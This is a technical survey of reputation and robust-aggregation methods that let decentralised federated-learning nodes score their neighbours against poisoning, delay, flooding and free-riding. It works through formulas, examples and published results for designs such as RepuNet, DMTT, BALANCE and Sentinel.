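# Reputation mechanisms for decentralised federated learning without a central server or blockchain

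## Why nodes without a server need to score one another

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leaves the machines that hold it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In their scheme, mobile devices each train a copy of a model on their own data, and a central server averages the results. Decentralised federated learning (DFL) has no central server. Each participating machine, or node, exchanges model parameters directly with a few others, its neighbours. The pattern of links is the topology, which may be a ring, a random graph or a full mesh, which links every node to every other.

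Without a server to vet contributions, each node has to judge those it receives from its neighbours. It can do this with a reputation mechanism, in which it keeps a score for each neighbour, built over several rounds from what it can observe. The score determines how much of that neighbour's model goes into its own.

Four recent designs use reputation in different ways. *RepuNet* (Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Murcia, has each node score its neighbours on the models they send, their timing and their message traffic. *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, 2025), from Purdue University, gives each node a small table of counts, which it uses to decide which nodes to ask for models and which to send them to. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues,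 2026) combines a reputation score with voting, in which small panels of nodes vote on each update and the wider network votes on each new model. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) presents DMTT, a protocol for mobile nodes that scores neighbours on their models and on whether they report truthfully which nodes are linked.

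### One round at one node

Node A, for example, might have five neighbours, B to F. It begins each round by training its model on its own data for a set number of passes. It then sends the resulting parameters to all five neighbours and waits for theirs. Once it has them, it averages the six models, including its own, and starts the next round from the average. No server announces when a round begins, so the nodes need another cue. In DMTT, they share a start time and a fixed round length, and each node follows its own clock. The wait also needs a limit, which Marroqui Penalva and colleagues set at 30 to 60 seconds in their experiments.

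The usual rule for the last step is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each model by the amount of data behind it:

new model of A = Σ (n_k / n) × θ_k

Here k runs over A and its five neighbours, θ_k is the model from node k, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total. If all six nodes hold equal amounts of data, each weight is 1/6. Suppose a certain parameter is 0.5 in the five honest models, and F sends 60:

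(5 × 0.5 + 60) / 6 ≈ 10.4

A's parameter is now about twenty times what any honest node computed. In the next round, A sends this model to its neighbours, so the damage reaches nodes that have no link to F.

Giving F a smaller weight does not solve the problem. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if every model has a fixed non-zero weight, a single Byzantine participant, one that may deviate from the protocol in any way, can force the average to any value. The attacker works out what the other models contribute, subtracts that from the target, and divides by its own weight. To set A's parameter to −3, F sends 6 × (−3) − 5 × 0.5 = −20.5. With a weight of 1/100, it would send a number further from zero. A weight of zero stops the attack, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, that requires a way to detect which participant is Byzantine.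 An attacker that cannot see the other models cannot hit an exact target, but it can still wreck the average.

Vaishnav and colleagues measured the effect with 100 simulated mobile nodes that learned to recognise six physical activities from smartphone sensor data (the UCI HAR dataset). The attackers sent models with heavy random noise and also lied about their links. With plain averaging, accuracy never rose above 22%, compared with about 17% for guessing. The smallest group of attackers was ten nodes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of one bad model, and the only support for that effect here is the arithmetic.

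### What a score has to catch

The behaviour in the example is called poisoning. A node sends a corrupted model, or trains on corrupted data, to damage or steer the models of others. In crude versions, the node adds noise to its update or reverses the update's sign. In a subtler version, called a backdoor, the attacker trains the model to respond normally unless an input contains a certain trigger pattern, so a neighbour that tests the model on ordinary data may find nothing wrong.

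A node can also do harm by sending a sound model late. Its neighbours then have to wait, go ahead without it, or mix in parameters from an earlier round. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested deliberate delays of 20 to 100 seconds, the longest of which exceed their time limit for aggregation. A node can also flood its neighbours with needless messages, which use up their bandwidth and processor time.

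Free-riding means taking other nodes' models and contributing none. Herath and colleagues call such nodes selfish, and use malicious for nodes that contribute often but badly. A free-rider sends no models, so filtering incoming models does not affect it. The sanction available to other nodes is to stop sending it models, so they have to use its score when deciding where to send models as well as when averaging them. This sanction has force because each node can send only a limited number of models. In the Purdue experiments, an ordinary node could send its model to only five others per round, and it ranked the nodes that asked. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (2026) models the problem as a game in which each node's payoff from sharing or refusing includes a bonus or penalty based on its accumulated reputation,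 partly so that sharing can still be worthwhile for a node whose neighbours all refuse.

Few mechanisms address all four behaviours. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues built RepuNet to handle poisoning, delay and flooding. They left out free-riding and Sybil attacks (one operator running many false identities), arguing that these require identity checks or secure exchanges. That seems right for Sybil attacks but too pessimistic for free-riding, since the Purdue mechanism detects a plain refusal to share by counting how many requests a neighbour answers.

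### Honest nodes with unusual data

Data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when its distribution differs between nodes, as when one smartwatch records a runner and another records somebody who mostly sits. McMahan and colleagues regarded this as a defining characteristic of federated learning. Experimenters usually simulate it by drawing each node's share of each class of example from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how even the shares are. At α = 0.1 a few nodes get most of a class, and the nodes' data become more similar as α grows.

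Unequal data lowers accuracy even without attackers. In tests with none on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' method fell from 78.9% at α = 1.0 to 73.2% at α = 0.1, where the data was more unequal. FedAvg's accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points over the same range, compared with 5.7 for their method.

The larger difficulty for a score is that a node with rare data resembles a poisoner. Training pulls a model towards its data, so the node's parameters lie far from everyone else's, as a poisoner's do. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) reports an experiment on images of handwritten digits, with no attackers. Half the examples were of one digit, a quarter were of a second, and so on. Rules that favour the middle of the received updates, such as the median, kept picking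 updates from the two most common digits, so the model never learned the other eight.

However, a node is sometimes right to ignore an honest neighbour. Vaishnav and colleagues stress that a neighbour with very different data can lower a node's accuracy on its own task, even if that neighbour is honest and well trained. A low score may therefore mean only that the two nodes' data differ. The reason for a low score hardly matters for A's own averaging, but it matters when A reports the score to another node, whose data may be quite similar to the rejected neighbour's.

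A node can always decline to collaborate, so collaboration should be judged against the local-only baseline, the accuracy the node reaches by training alone. Attacks on the exchange of models cannot lower this baseline, and it can be surprisingly high. In the activity-recognition experiment, each node had about 73 examples on average and still scored around 92% alone, probably because it was tested only on its own narrow mix of activities. Krum, a filtering rule from Blanchard and colleagues, scored 73% to 82% when attackers made up 40% to 60% of the network. That was far better than plain averaging, whose accuracy collapsed, but the nodes would have done better to ignore one another. DMTT clearly beat the baseline when attackers were few, scoring 96.0% when they made up a tenth of the network. At 40% to 60% attackers, its reported accuracy on this dataset is about 88% to 91%, slightly below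 local-only training, although Vaishnav and colleagues state that it beats the baseline at every fraction.

### Reputation and robust aggregation

Krum is a robust aggregation method. Such methods limit the effect of bad models within a single round and keep no record of past behaviour. For each of n models, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other models, where f is the number of attackers the designer allows for, then keeps the model with the smallest total. With A's six models and f = 1, each total covers the three nearest models, and the model with a value of 60 is too far from the others to be selected.

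Rules like Krum were designed for a server that sees every participant at once, but many DFL nodes see only a handful. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of models compared. Six models satisfy this for one attacker but not for two. A node in a ring holds only three models, its own and two from neighbours, so it has no guarantee against even one attacker.

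A patient attacker can bias the average by sending values that look ordinary. Suppose honest values of the parameter vary between 0.4 and 0.6 because each node trains on a random sample. If F sends 0.6 every time, it looks ordinary in every round but still raises A's average by about 0.017 per round. With a record of twenty rounds, A could see that F's value is always at the top of the range.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every rule whose output would stay the same if somebody reshuffled the senders' identities in each round. This includes Krum, the median and any other rule without memory. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the expected error never falls below a constant multiple of δσ²/μ, where δ is the attackers' share of participants, σ² is the variance of the honest updates, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.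 The bound rises with σ² because noisier honest updates make attacks harder to detect, and it rises as μ falls because a flatter loss corrects the model less strongly. The theorem assumes a server and at least four attackers, so it does not strictly cover a node with five neighbours, but the attack does not need a server.

Memory helps only if identities last. If a different set of participants could turn Byzantine in every round, the same lower bound would apply to all algorithms, with or without history. Memory also does not have to take the form of a score. Karimireddy and colleagues propose momentum, which averages each participant's updates over time so that the noise in honest updates cancels and a consistent bias from an attacker stands out. They call reputation schemes heuristic and object that such schemes have to rely on participants to report correct statistics. That objection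 is weaker against a score that a node builds entirely from its own measurements, but it applies fully once nodes accept scores from one another.

Jia and colleagues offer some evidence that reputation helps against patient attackers. When a fifth of their nodes colluded to send updates just inside the normal spread of honest ones, reputation weighting reached 67.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4% for Krum. Most of their results come from single runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a nine-point gap. In a test with unreliable nodes, the scores took about 50 rounds to separate good nodes from bad, and until then the method did about as well as FedAvg.

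Many designs compute reputation from the results of a robust rule. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), the score is a running average of how often, and by how wide a margin, a participant's updates pass a robust filter. Herath and colleagues similarly measure trust as the share of a neighbour's models that pass a version of Krum. Such a score reproduces the filter's mistakes and makes them last longer. If the filter rejects a node with rare data every round, the node's reputation will end up near zero, and the mechanism cannot distinguish it from an attacker.

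### Where the score is kept

A server can keep the scores, as in *FLARE* (2025), which rates each client on the consistency of its performance, how far its updates stray from the rest, and its behaviour over time. The server receives every update, so it can compare them all, but every node has to trust it and scoring stops if it fails. A ledger, an append-only record that several machines keep in agreement (a blockchain is one kind), removes that single point of failure, but reaching agreement takes extra work. Each node can also keep its own table of scores. This takes little work, but each node has only partial information, so two nodes may score the same neighbour quite differently.

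A description of any of these arrangements should state how much computation, messaging and storage each node needs. The scores add little traffic. Jia and colleagues put it at about 2.5 megabytes per node over 100 rounds, compared with about 45 megabytes for a single model update. Testing models and agreeing on verdicts are more likely to require substantial resources. Resilience claims should specify the attack, the fraction of attackers and the local-only baseline. To judge how decentralised a system is, readers should check what its nodes must still share. OpenCLAW-Nexus has no server, for example, but its nodes must all rely on the same public set of 5,000 test images.

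| Design | Behaviour it targets | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| RepuNet, Marroqui Penalva and colleagues | Poisoning, delay, flooding | The node's own measurements; neighbours' scores are an optional addition |
| Purdue mechanism, Herath and colleagues | Free-riding, poisoning | The node's own counts and its own filter |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus, Jia and colleagues | Poisoning, unreliable training, Sybil votes | Majority votes by at least three evaluator nodes on each update; a reputation-weighted vote on each new model |
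| DMTT, Vaishnav and colleagues | Poisoning, false reports about links | The node's own tests of models and links; signed reports from others, which it checks against witnesses |

Only the Purdue mechanism is purely local in every configuration. RepuNet is also local if the operator switches off feedback (the scores that nodes report to one another). DMTT keeps its scores at the nodes but uses other nodes' reports about the network, and OpenCLAW-Nexus depends on shared evaluation and voting.

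Much of this difference comes from what the nodes are training. OpenCLAW-Nexus produces one common model, so its nodes have to agree on which version is current, which a server would otherwise decide. In DMTT, each node trains a personalised model for its own data, so two nodes can keep rating the same neighbour differently without ever having to agree.

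## Measuring a neighbour's model: similarity, size of change and performance on local data

Node A can compare a neighbour's model with A's own model, compare it with what that neighbour sent before, or test it on A's local data. The comparisons take only arithmetic on the parameters. Testing takes longer, but it measures more directly whether the model would improve A's predictions.

### Similarity

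A model's parameters form a long vector, so A can use any standard measure of how alike two vectors are. In RepuNet, Marroqui Penalva and colleagues use four. For A's model a and a neighbour's model b, they are:

- Cosine similarity: (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)
- Euclidean distance: √Σ(a_k − b_k)²
- Manhattan distance: Σ|a_k − b_k|
- Pearson correlation: the cosine similarity of the two vectors after subtracting from each its own mean

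Here ‖a‖ = √Σa_k² is the norm, or length, of a. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, and ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance gives more weight than Manhattan distance to changes concentrated in a few parameters. If one parameter differs by 1, both distances are 1. If 100 parameters differ by 0.01 each, the Manhattan distance is still 1 but the Euclidean distance is 0.1. All four measures need a single pass over the parameters for each neighbour, which takes negligible computation compared with training.

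Suppose A's model has three parameters, (1, 2, −2), so its norm is 3. B is honest. D sends A's parameters with 2 added to each, and F sends them multiplied by 100.

| Model received | Norm | Cosine | Pearson | Euclidean | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: (2, 2, −1) | 3 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.4 | 2 |
| D: (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 6 |
| F: (100, 200, −200) | 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 297 | 495 |

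Cosine similarity ranks F as A's best neighbour, although averaging F's model into A's would ruin A's model. The norm is enough to detect F. Pearson correlation misses D as well as F, because subtracting the mean removes any constant that an attacker adds to every parameter.

RepuNet combines the four measures into a weighted average, similarity = Σ w_k S_k. The formula doesn't specify the weights or how to convert a distance, which grows as models diverge, into a score that falls. If A converts each distance d to 1/(1 + d) and weights all four measures equally, B scores 0.65, D 0.53 and F 0.50. F's two perfect scores for direction offset its two near-zero scores for distance, so despite a hundredfold error it scores only 0.15 less than B, an honest neighbour. Testing the norm separately avoids this, because a good cosine can't then offset a bad norm.

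### Size, and change since earlier rounds

DMTT includes such a test. Vaishnav and colleagues reject any model whose norm exceeds a set multiple of the receiving node's own. With a multiple of 5, A would accept norms up to 15, so it would reject F and keep D. The test ignores direction, so norm and cosine similarity work best together. A model with every sign reversed has the same norm as the original and passes, although its cosine similarity to the original is −1.

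A node can also shrink an oversized model instead of rejecting it. *Sentinel* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each layer of a neighbour's model by min(1, own layer's norm / neighbour's layer's norm). If A treats the three parameters as one layer, F's model shrinks back to (1, 2, −2) and does no harm. This formula follows the paper's text. The paper's pseudocode inverts the ratio, which would leave oversized layers untouched and shrink small ones further.

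RepuNet measures change over time. Each round, the node works out the fraction f of parameters that changed, along with an associated threshold t, presumably the amount by which a parameter must move to count as changed. It keeps a history of both and derives an upper limit for each from the mean μ and standard deviation σ:

limit for f = (μ_f + σ_f) × 1.05

limit for t = (μ_t + σ_t) × 1.10

A value within its limit scores 1.0. Above the limit, the node computes the relative deviation P and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

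P = |f − μ_f| / μ_f

S = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−P))

The score drops abruptly at the limit, although Marroqui Penalva and colleagues describe the penalty as smoothed. The formula gives 0.5 at P = 0 and less as P rises. It applies only to values above the limit, which are also above the mean, so P is always positive and the score falls from 1.0 to below 0.5. With a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is 0.4725, so a fraction of 0.47 scores 1.0 and a fraction of 0.48 scores 0.45. If honest fractions follow a normal distribution, an honest neighbour will cross the limit in about one round in fourteen.

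Two later steps make this drop smaller. The node averages the scores for f and t equally, so a neighbour that crosses only the limit for f gets about 0.73. The node then blends that result with the previous round's. A designer who wants a gradual penalty could use 2/(1 + e^P) and measure P from the limit instead of the mean, so that the score starts at 1.0 and declines.

The signal responds to crude poisoning. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues logged one node's scores for a malicious neighbour that began its attack in round 7. In that round, the score for parameters changed fell from 0.75 to 0.33, and the score for similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.42. However, f does not measure whether the changes were good. It also sets no lower limit on change, so a neighbour that resends the same model every round scores 1.0. An attacker that increases its changes slowly also raises the mean, and therefore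 the limit.

### Distance tests with one's own model as the reference

A single distance can cover both direction and size if A scales it to its own model. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, do this in a rule called BALANCE. In round t of T, A accepts neighbour j's model θ_j only if

‖θ_A − θ_j‖ ≤ γ × e^(−κt/T) × ‖θ_A‖

The parameter γ sets the initial tolerance and κ sets how fast it shrinks. With the defaults, γ = 0.3 and κ = 1, A accepts models within 30% of its own norm at the start and within 11% at the end. The tolerance tightens because honest models should grow more alike as training converges. A averages the models it accepts and, by default, combines that average with its own model at equal weight.

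BALANCE computes one distance per neighbour and needs no extra messages or estimate of how many neighbours are malicious. A compares each model with its own rather than with a median of all the models, so attackers do not gain control of the test by outnumbering honest neighbours. However, the tolerance is hard to set. In the three-parameter example, honest B differs from A by 47% of A's norm, so A would reject it even in the first round. Fang and colleagues found in their experiments that a large κ made nodes reject honest neighbours, while a large γ let malicious models in.

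*UBAR*, an earlier rule of this type from *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), also tests models on local data. A first keeps the share of its neighbours it believes to be honest, choosing those whose models are nearest its own by Euclidean distance. It then computes each remaining model's loss, a measure of prediction error, on a random sample of its training data. It averages the models whose loss is no higher than its own model's. If none qualifies, it uses the one with the lowest loss.

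Models that are close in distance may still perform very differently, so the loss test can remove a bad model that passed the distance test. The distance test, in turn, reduces the number of models A has to run. But A has to know roughly what share of its neighbours is honest, which it does not know in practice. Also, when every candidate is worse than A's own model, the fallback still mixes one of them in, although ignoring them all would be safer.

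Attackers can manipulate a reference that comes from a node's own data, although *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* argues that they never can. After the first round, A's model already contains parameters from its neighbours, so a bad model that A accepts once changes the reference for the next test.

### Performance on local data

Sentinel turns loss into a weight. After removing models with low cosine similarity, each node runs the rest on a small sample from its own validation data, which it holds back from training. The sample is a third of the validation set or at least 300 examples. The node averages each neighbour's loss over the rounds in which it measured it. If l_A is A's own average loss and l_j is neighbour j's, the weight is

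w_j = exp(−max(l_j − l_A, 0) / l_A)

A neighbour that does at least as well as A gets a weight of 1, and any weight below a set threshold becomes 0. Dividing by A's own loss, l_A, makes the rule stricter as A improves. A neighbour whose loss is 0.1 higher than A's gets a weight of 0.82 when A's loss is 0.5, but 0.14 when A's loss is 0.05.

Testing neighbours' models on local data takes one forward pass, a single run of the model on one input, per example per neighbour. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, each node had nine neighbours and about 6,000 training examples, which it went through three times per round. Testing all nine models and its own on 300 examples takes 3,000 forward passes. Training takes more than 16,000, each followed by a backward pass, which requires more computation. The amount of testing is manageable there, but it grows with each added neighbour,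 while the amount of training stays the same.

A later paper from the same group, *Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024), keeps similarity and loss separate. It applies moving-target defence, which repeatedly changes a system's configuration to make it harder to attack. Each node plots its neighbours by cosine similarity and validation loss, then runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points without being given the number of groups. If DBSCAN finds more than one group, the node sets its thresholds at the boundaries between them. This avoids a fixed cut-off, but honest neighbours with two distinct kinds of data could also form two groups.

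A high loss has several possible causes. The neighbour may be malicious, it may never have encountered data like A's, or A's examples may be hard for any model. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT*, try to separate unfamiliar data from hard data. Their framework, MURMURA, is the basis of DMTT's model score. It replaces the usual output layer, which produces only probabilities, with one that produces an amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes. Then

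S = Σ(e_k + 1) and u = K/S

The probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S. The uncertainty u is 1 when the model has no evidence for any class and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. With six activities to recognise, three cases look like this:

| Evidence for the six classes | S | u | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 for one, almost none for the rest | 60 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 27 for each of two, almost none for the rest | 60 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
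| Almost none for any | 6 | 1.0 | 0.17 |

In the middle row, the model has plenty of evidence but the data are ambiguous, as when a person is halfway between sitting and standing. In the bottom row, the model has learned nothing relevant. A should exclude a neighbour whose model usually gives results like those in the bottom row, but should not exclude one just because the examples are hard.

MURMURA averages u over up to 100 validation examples per neighbour and combines the average, ū, with the model's accuracy on them, a:

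score = (1 − ū) × (w × a + 1 − w)

The weight w is 0.5 by default, and a further penalty applies when ū exceeds 0.7. The minimum score for inclusion starts at 0.15, because all models are uncertain early in training, and later rises to about 0.25. If no neighbour qualifies, the node keeps its own model unchanged, which is safer than UBAR's fallback.

A serious gap in the formula is that a neighbour whose model is always confident and always wrong, perhaps because it trained on false labels, can still score well. With ū = 0 and a = 0, it scores 0.5, twice the highest threshold, and gets half the weight of a perfect neighbour. An attacker can also reduce u directly. The evidence is the exponential of the network's raw output, so adding 5 to every output multiplies all the evidence by about 148 without changing which class comes first.

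Raising w to 0.9 would cut the score of the confidently wrong neighbour to 0.1, below the threshold in every round. This should have little effect on accuracy, which barely changed when Rangwala and colleagues varied w between 0.3 and 0.9, although those tests had no attackers. DMTT instead requires a neighbour's score to reach a set fraction of the score that the node's own model gets on the same data. A fraction well above one half would exclude the confidently wrong model once the node's own model is good.

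All these rules assume that nodes exchange parameters. Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, use predictions alone, so neighbours can run models of different designs. A sends inputs to its neighbours and receives class probabilities back. For each neighbour it computes six features:

- how far the neighbour's mix of predicted classes overlaps with A's own mix of classes
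- how far the two mixes diverge, by a second measure (Kullback–Leibler divergence)
- how evenly the neighbour's predictions spread over the classes
- the neighbour's average accuracy per class
- its accuracy weighted by how common each class is in A's data
- how many links the neighbour has

A small neural network turns the features into weights, and A trains it so that the weighted combination of predictions fits A's own validation labels. With 50 nodes on CIFAR-10, this reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 81.2% when nodes fitted one free weight per neighbour to the same labels and 84.9% for a simpler method based on accuracy per class. Each node must keep some labelled data out of training to judge its neighbours. Lanier and colleagues leave robustness to attacks for future work. If A reuses its validation inputs, an attacker could recognise them, answer them correctly and give bad answers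 to everything else.

### Honest neighbours with different data

Non-IID data weakens the similarity measure most directly. In their moving-target paper, Feng and colleagues trained three models on handwritten digits, two honest and one poisoned with flipped labels. When every node's data had the same distribution, the cosine similarity was 0.75 between the two honest models and about 0.5 between an honest model and the poisoned one. With non-IID data, the figures were 0.59 and 0.54. This result comes from a single set of three models, but it shows that the gap in which to set a threshold may be small.

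Loss has the same weakness for a different reason. A neighbour with rare data performs badly on A's examples because it trained on different ones. Sentinel can therefore lower performance even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) was 0.754, close to the 0.764 of plain averaging. With non-IID data at α = 0.5, it scored 0.448, against 0.599 for plain averaging. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive filtering and acknowledge that the validation step can penalise nodes that hold genuine minority patterns. The harm depends on the task, since Sentinel did no worse than plain averaging on a dataset of short texts and one of purchase records.

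Results for BALANCE conflict. In a test without attackers, Fang and colleagues gave each of 20 nodes digits from only three classes. The worst node's error was 10% under both BALANCE and plain averaging, and 42% under UBAR. UBAR's second stage could explain its result, because few models trained on other digits will beat a node's own model on that node's digits. But when Rangwala and colleagues tested 30 nodes on smartphone activity data at α = 0.1, average accuracy was 75.3% under BALANCE and 85.6% under plain averaging. On a second activity dataset, PAMAP2, BALANCE did better, at 98.4% against 90.5%. A tolerance that suits one dataset can evidently be much too tight for another, so a designer should measure the distances between honest models before choosing γ.

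MURMURA's accuracy was the most stable in Rangwala and colleagues' comparison. Averaged over three datasets, it fell by 0.9 percentage points between α = 1.0 and α = 0.1, while that of plain averaging fell by 19.3 points. Results on individual datasets varied much more. MURMURA gained 8.8 points on PAMAP2 but lost 8.7 on PPG-DaLiA, a dataset of pulse and motion readings, where UBAR beat it by 12 points at α = 0.1. The comparison also lacks a local-only baseline. At α = 0.1 each node holds only one or two classes, so a node may do very well alone. In that case, a rule that excluded most neighbours would also look stable.

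### Small deviations inside the honest spread

A coordinated attacker can send a model that is as close to A's as an honest neighbour's. Suppose honest models have d parameters, and each parameter varies around a common mean with standard deviation σ, independently at each node. The squared distance between A's model and an honest neighbour's is then about 2dσ², because each model contributes dσ². If F sends the mean plus σ in every parameter, the squared distance is also about 2dσ², with dσ² from A's own variation and dσ² from F's shift.

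No threshold on Euclidean distance can separate F from an honest neighbour in this case. If F's shift is smaller than σ, its model is closer to A's than the honest neighbours' models are, and UBAR's first stage would rank it above them. If A averages six models equally, a shift of σ biases every parameter by σ/6 per round. F needs estimates of the mean and of σ, which colluding nodes can get by pooling the models they receive. Non-IID data increases σ and therefore the size of the shift that F can hide.

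If two attackers send the same shifted model, they double its effect. Their models are also at zero distance from each other, which A could notice by comparing its neighbours' models in pairs (ten comparisons for five neighbours). BALANCE and UBAR don't make these comparisons, since both compare each neighbour's model only with A's. Krum does, but it favours the matching pair because each copy reduces the other's total distance. The attackers could also make the match less obvious by adding a little random noise to each copy.

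BALANCE at least limits the damage. If A accepts five neighbours, one exactly at the limit can move A's new model by 3% of its norm in the first round (half the weight, times a fifth, times 30%) and by about 1.1% in the last. Fang and colleagues' convergence proof, which assumes identically distributed data, accordingly leaves a residual error proportional to γ. In their experiments, an attacker that knew every honest model and the rule raised the worst node's error by only one to three percentage points.

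Tests on data can detect a harmful shift that distance measures miss, but only if the sample is large enough. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points on 100 examples and 1.7 points on 300. Running A's own model on the same examples reduces the noise in the comparison, but A will still struggle to notice a one-point loss in a single round. Averaging over rounds helps if A draws new examples each time, but it does not help detect a backdoor.

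### The privacy cost of inspection

To compute these signals from parameters, A has to read each neighbour's model separately. Encrypted aggregation prevents this by letting A learn only the neighbours' combined model. This protects privacy, since a model's parameters can reveal something about the data used to train it. Fang and colleagues cite work showing that DFL is vulnerable to such privacy attacks. Suppose four neighbours each send 0.5 for some parameter and a fifth, F, sends 60. Under encrypted aggregation, A would learn only that the total is 62. It could tell that something is wrong but not which neighbour is responsible, so it would have nothing to enter in F's record.

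Vaishnav and colleagues describe a design for mobile DFL that protects models with secret sharing, which splits a model into pieces that reveal it only when combined. The design does not inspect models and assumes that participants follow the protocol and at most try to learn from what they receive, so it offers no defence against poisoning. They also mention a blockchain design that protects models with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and detects malicious updates, but requires extra infrastructure.

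Another option is to keep updates readable but hide who wrote them. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), participants forward updates for one another, so a central model manager can inspect an update without linking it to its author. A good update raises its author's reputation by δ/2, and one of the participants that forwarded it gets the same increase as an incentive to help. However, the scheme depends on the manager, whereas a DFL node has no manager and receives models directly from neighbours it knows.

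Exchanging only predictions, as Lanier and colleagues do, keeps the parameters private but requires A to send its neighbours the validation inputs it wants to test their models on. A keeps the labels, but the inputs may be data that federated learning was meant to keep on the device, such as medical images or sensor recordings.

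## Measuring a neighbour's timing, traffic and reciprocity

A node can time a neighbour's messages, count them and record which requests go unanswered without reading any model parameters. These measurements can therefore still be used when encryption hides individual models. They detect delay, flooding and free-riding, but a slow machine or a weak link can produce the same readings.

### Arrival time

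RepuNet's latency score compares the arrival of each model with earlier arrivals. A calculates it as follows:

1. A measures the time from the start of the round to the model's arrival. If the model belongs to an earlier round, A counts from the start of that round.
2. A averages the latencies it recorded in the past and sets a limit at 150% of the average.
3. A model within the limit scores 1.0. A later one scores 1/(1 + e^(Δt/τ)), where Δt is the latency minus the average and τ is an adjustable tolerance.
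4. A smooths the result: new score = μ × this round's score + (1 − μ) × previous score.

If no model arrives, A halves the previous score. In the first few rounds, when A has little history, it also takes about 5% off each score.

Marroqui Penalva and colleagues don't give values for τ or μ. Suppose the average latency is 10 seconds, so the limit is 15 seconds, and that τ is 10 seconds, μ is 0.7 and the previous score is 1.0.

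| Model arrives after | Score this round | Score after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 seconds | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 30 seconds | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Never | – | 0.50 |

The penalty starts abruptly, as it does in RepuNet's score for changed parameters, so a difference of two seconds can almost halve a neighbour's score. In the last two rows, a neighbour that is 20 seconds late scores less than one that sends nothing. If both repeat the behaviour, this is still true in the second round, but the silent neighbour scores lower from the third round on. A designer could avoid ranking the late neighbour below the silent one by treating a missing model as if it had arrived at the time limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, the silent neighbour would score 0.30 in the first round.

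The formula also does not specify whose past latencies A should average. If A uses each neighbour's own history, a machine that is always slow keeps a perfect score, which is fair to honest nodes with old hardware. But a neighbour can then raise its own limit. If it takes 10 seconds in the first round and then always takes as long as the limit allows, it will take 50 seconds by round 20 without scoring below 1.0. Averaging over all neighbours makes this harder, but it penalises slow honest machines every round. Using each neighbour's own average together with a fixed maximum delay would stop the drift without penalising ordinary differences in speed.

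Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested the score on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with attackers that delayed their models on purpose:

| Delay | Share of attackers | Topology and timing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 30–60% | Full mesh, every round |
| 30 seconds | 30% | Random graph, every round |
| 40–60 seconds | 30% | Full mesh, every round |
| 80 seconds | 30% | Full mesh, every second, third or fourth round |
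| 100 seconds | 30–60% | Full mesh, every round |

The attackers lost reputation in every configuration. In two scenarios, their average score was more than 0.3 below that of honest nodes by round 2. Honest nodes' training time stayed stable, while attackers completed fewer rounds. Attackers that delayed only in some rounds regained part of their reputation between those rounds.

Without an attack, training took 5 minutes with reputation off and 5.7 minutes with it on. The general set-up had 20 rounds, so a normal round lasted about 15 seconds with reputation off. Even the shortest delay was longer than that, so the tests show that RepuNet detects very long delays but not how it handles a neighbour that is a few seconds late. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues report no accuracy figures for these tests, so it is unclear how much the delays harmed the models or how much the score helped.

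A low score shortens A's wait only if A stops waiting for neighbours whose models it will not use. RepuNet discards a distrusted neighbour's model when averaging, but an attacker that aims to delay A still succeeds if A waits for that model to arrive.

### Message volume

To detect flooding, RepuNet compares the number of messages m from a neighbour with the counts from the previous round. The reference is the 25th percentile of those counts, P25, the value that a quarter of them fall at or below. This low reference is hard for a few flooders to raise. The node then computes:

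relative increase = max((m − P25) / P25, 0)

margin = (σ + 1) / (log(1 + P25) + 1)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the previous round's counts, so the margin widens when traffic varies more. An increase within the margin costs nothing. Above it, the node multiplies the neighbour's score by

exp(−[log(1 + increase − margin) / log(1 + margin)]²)

The original also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

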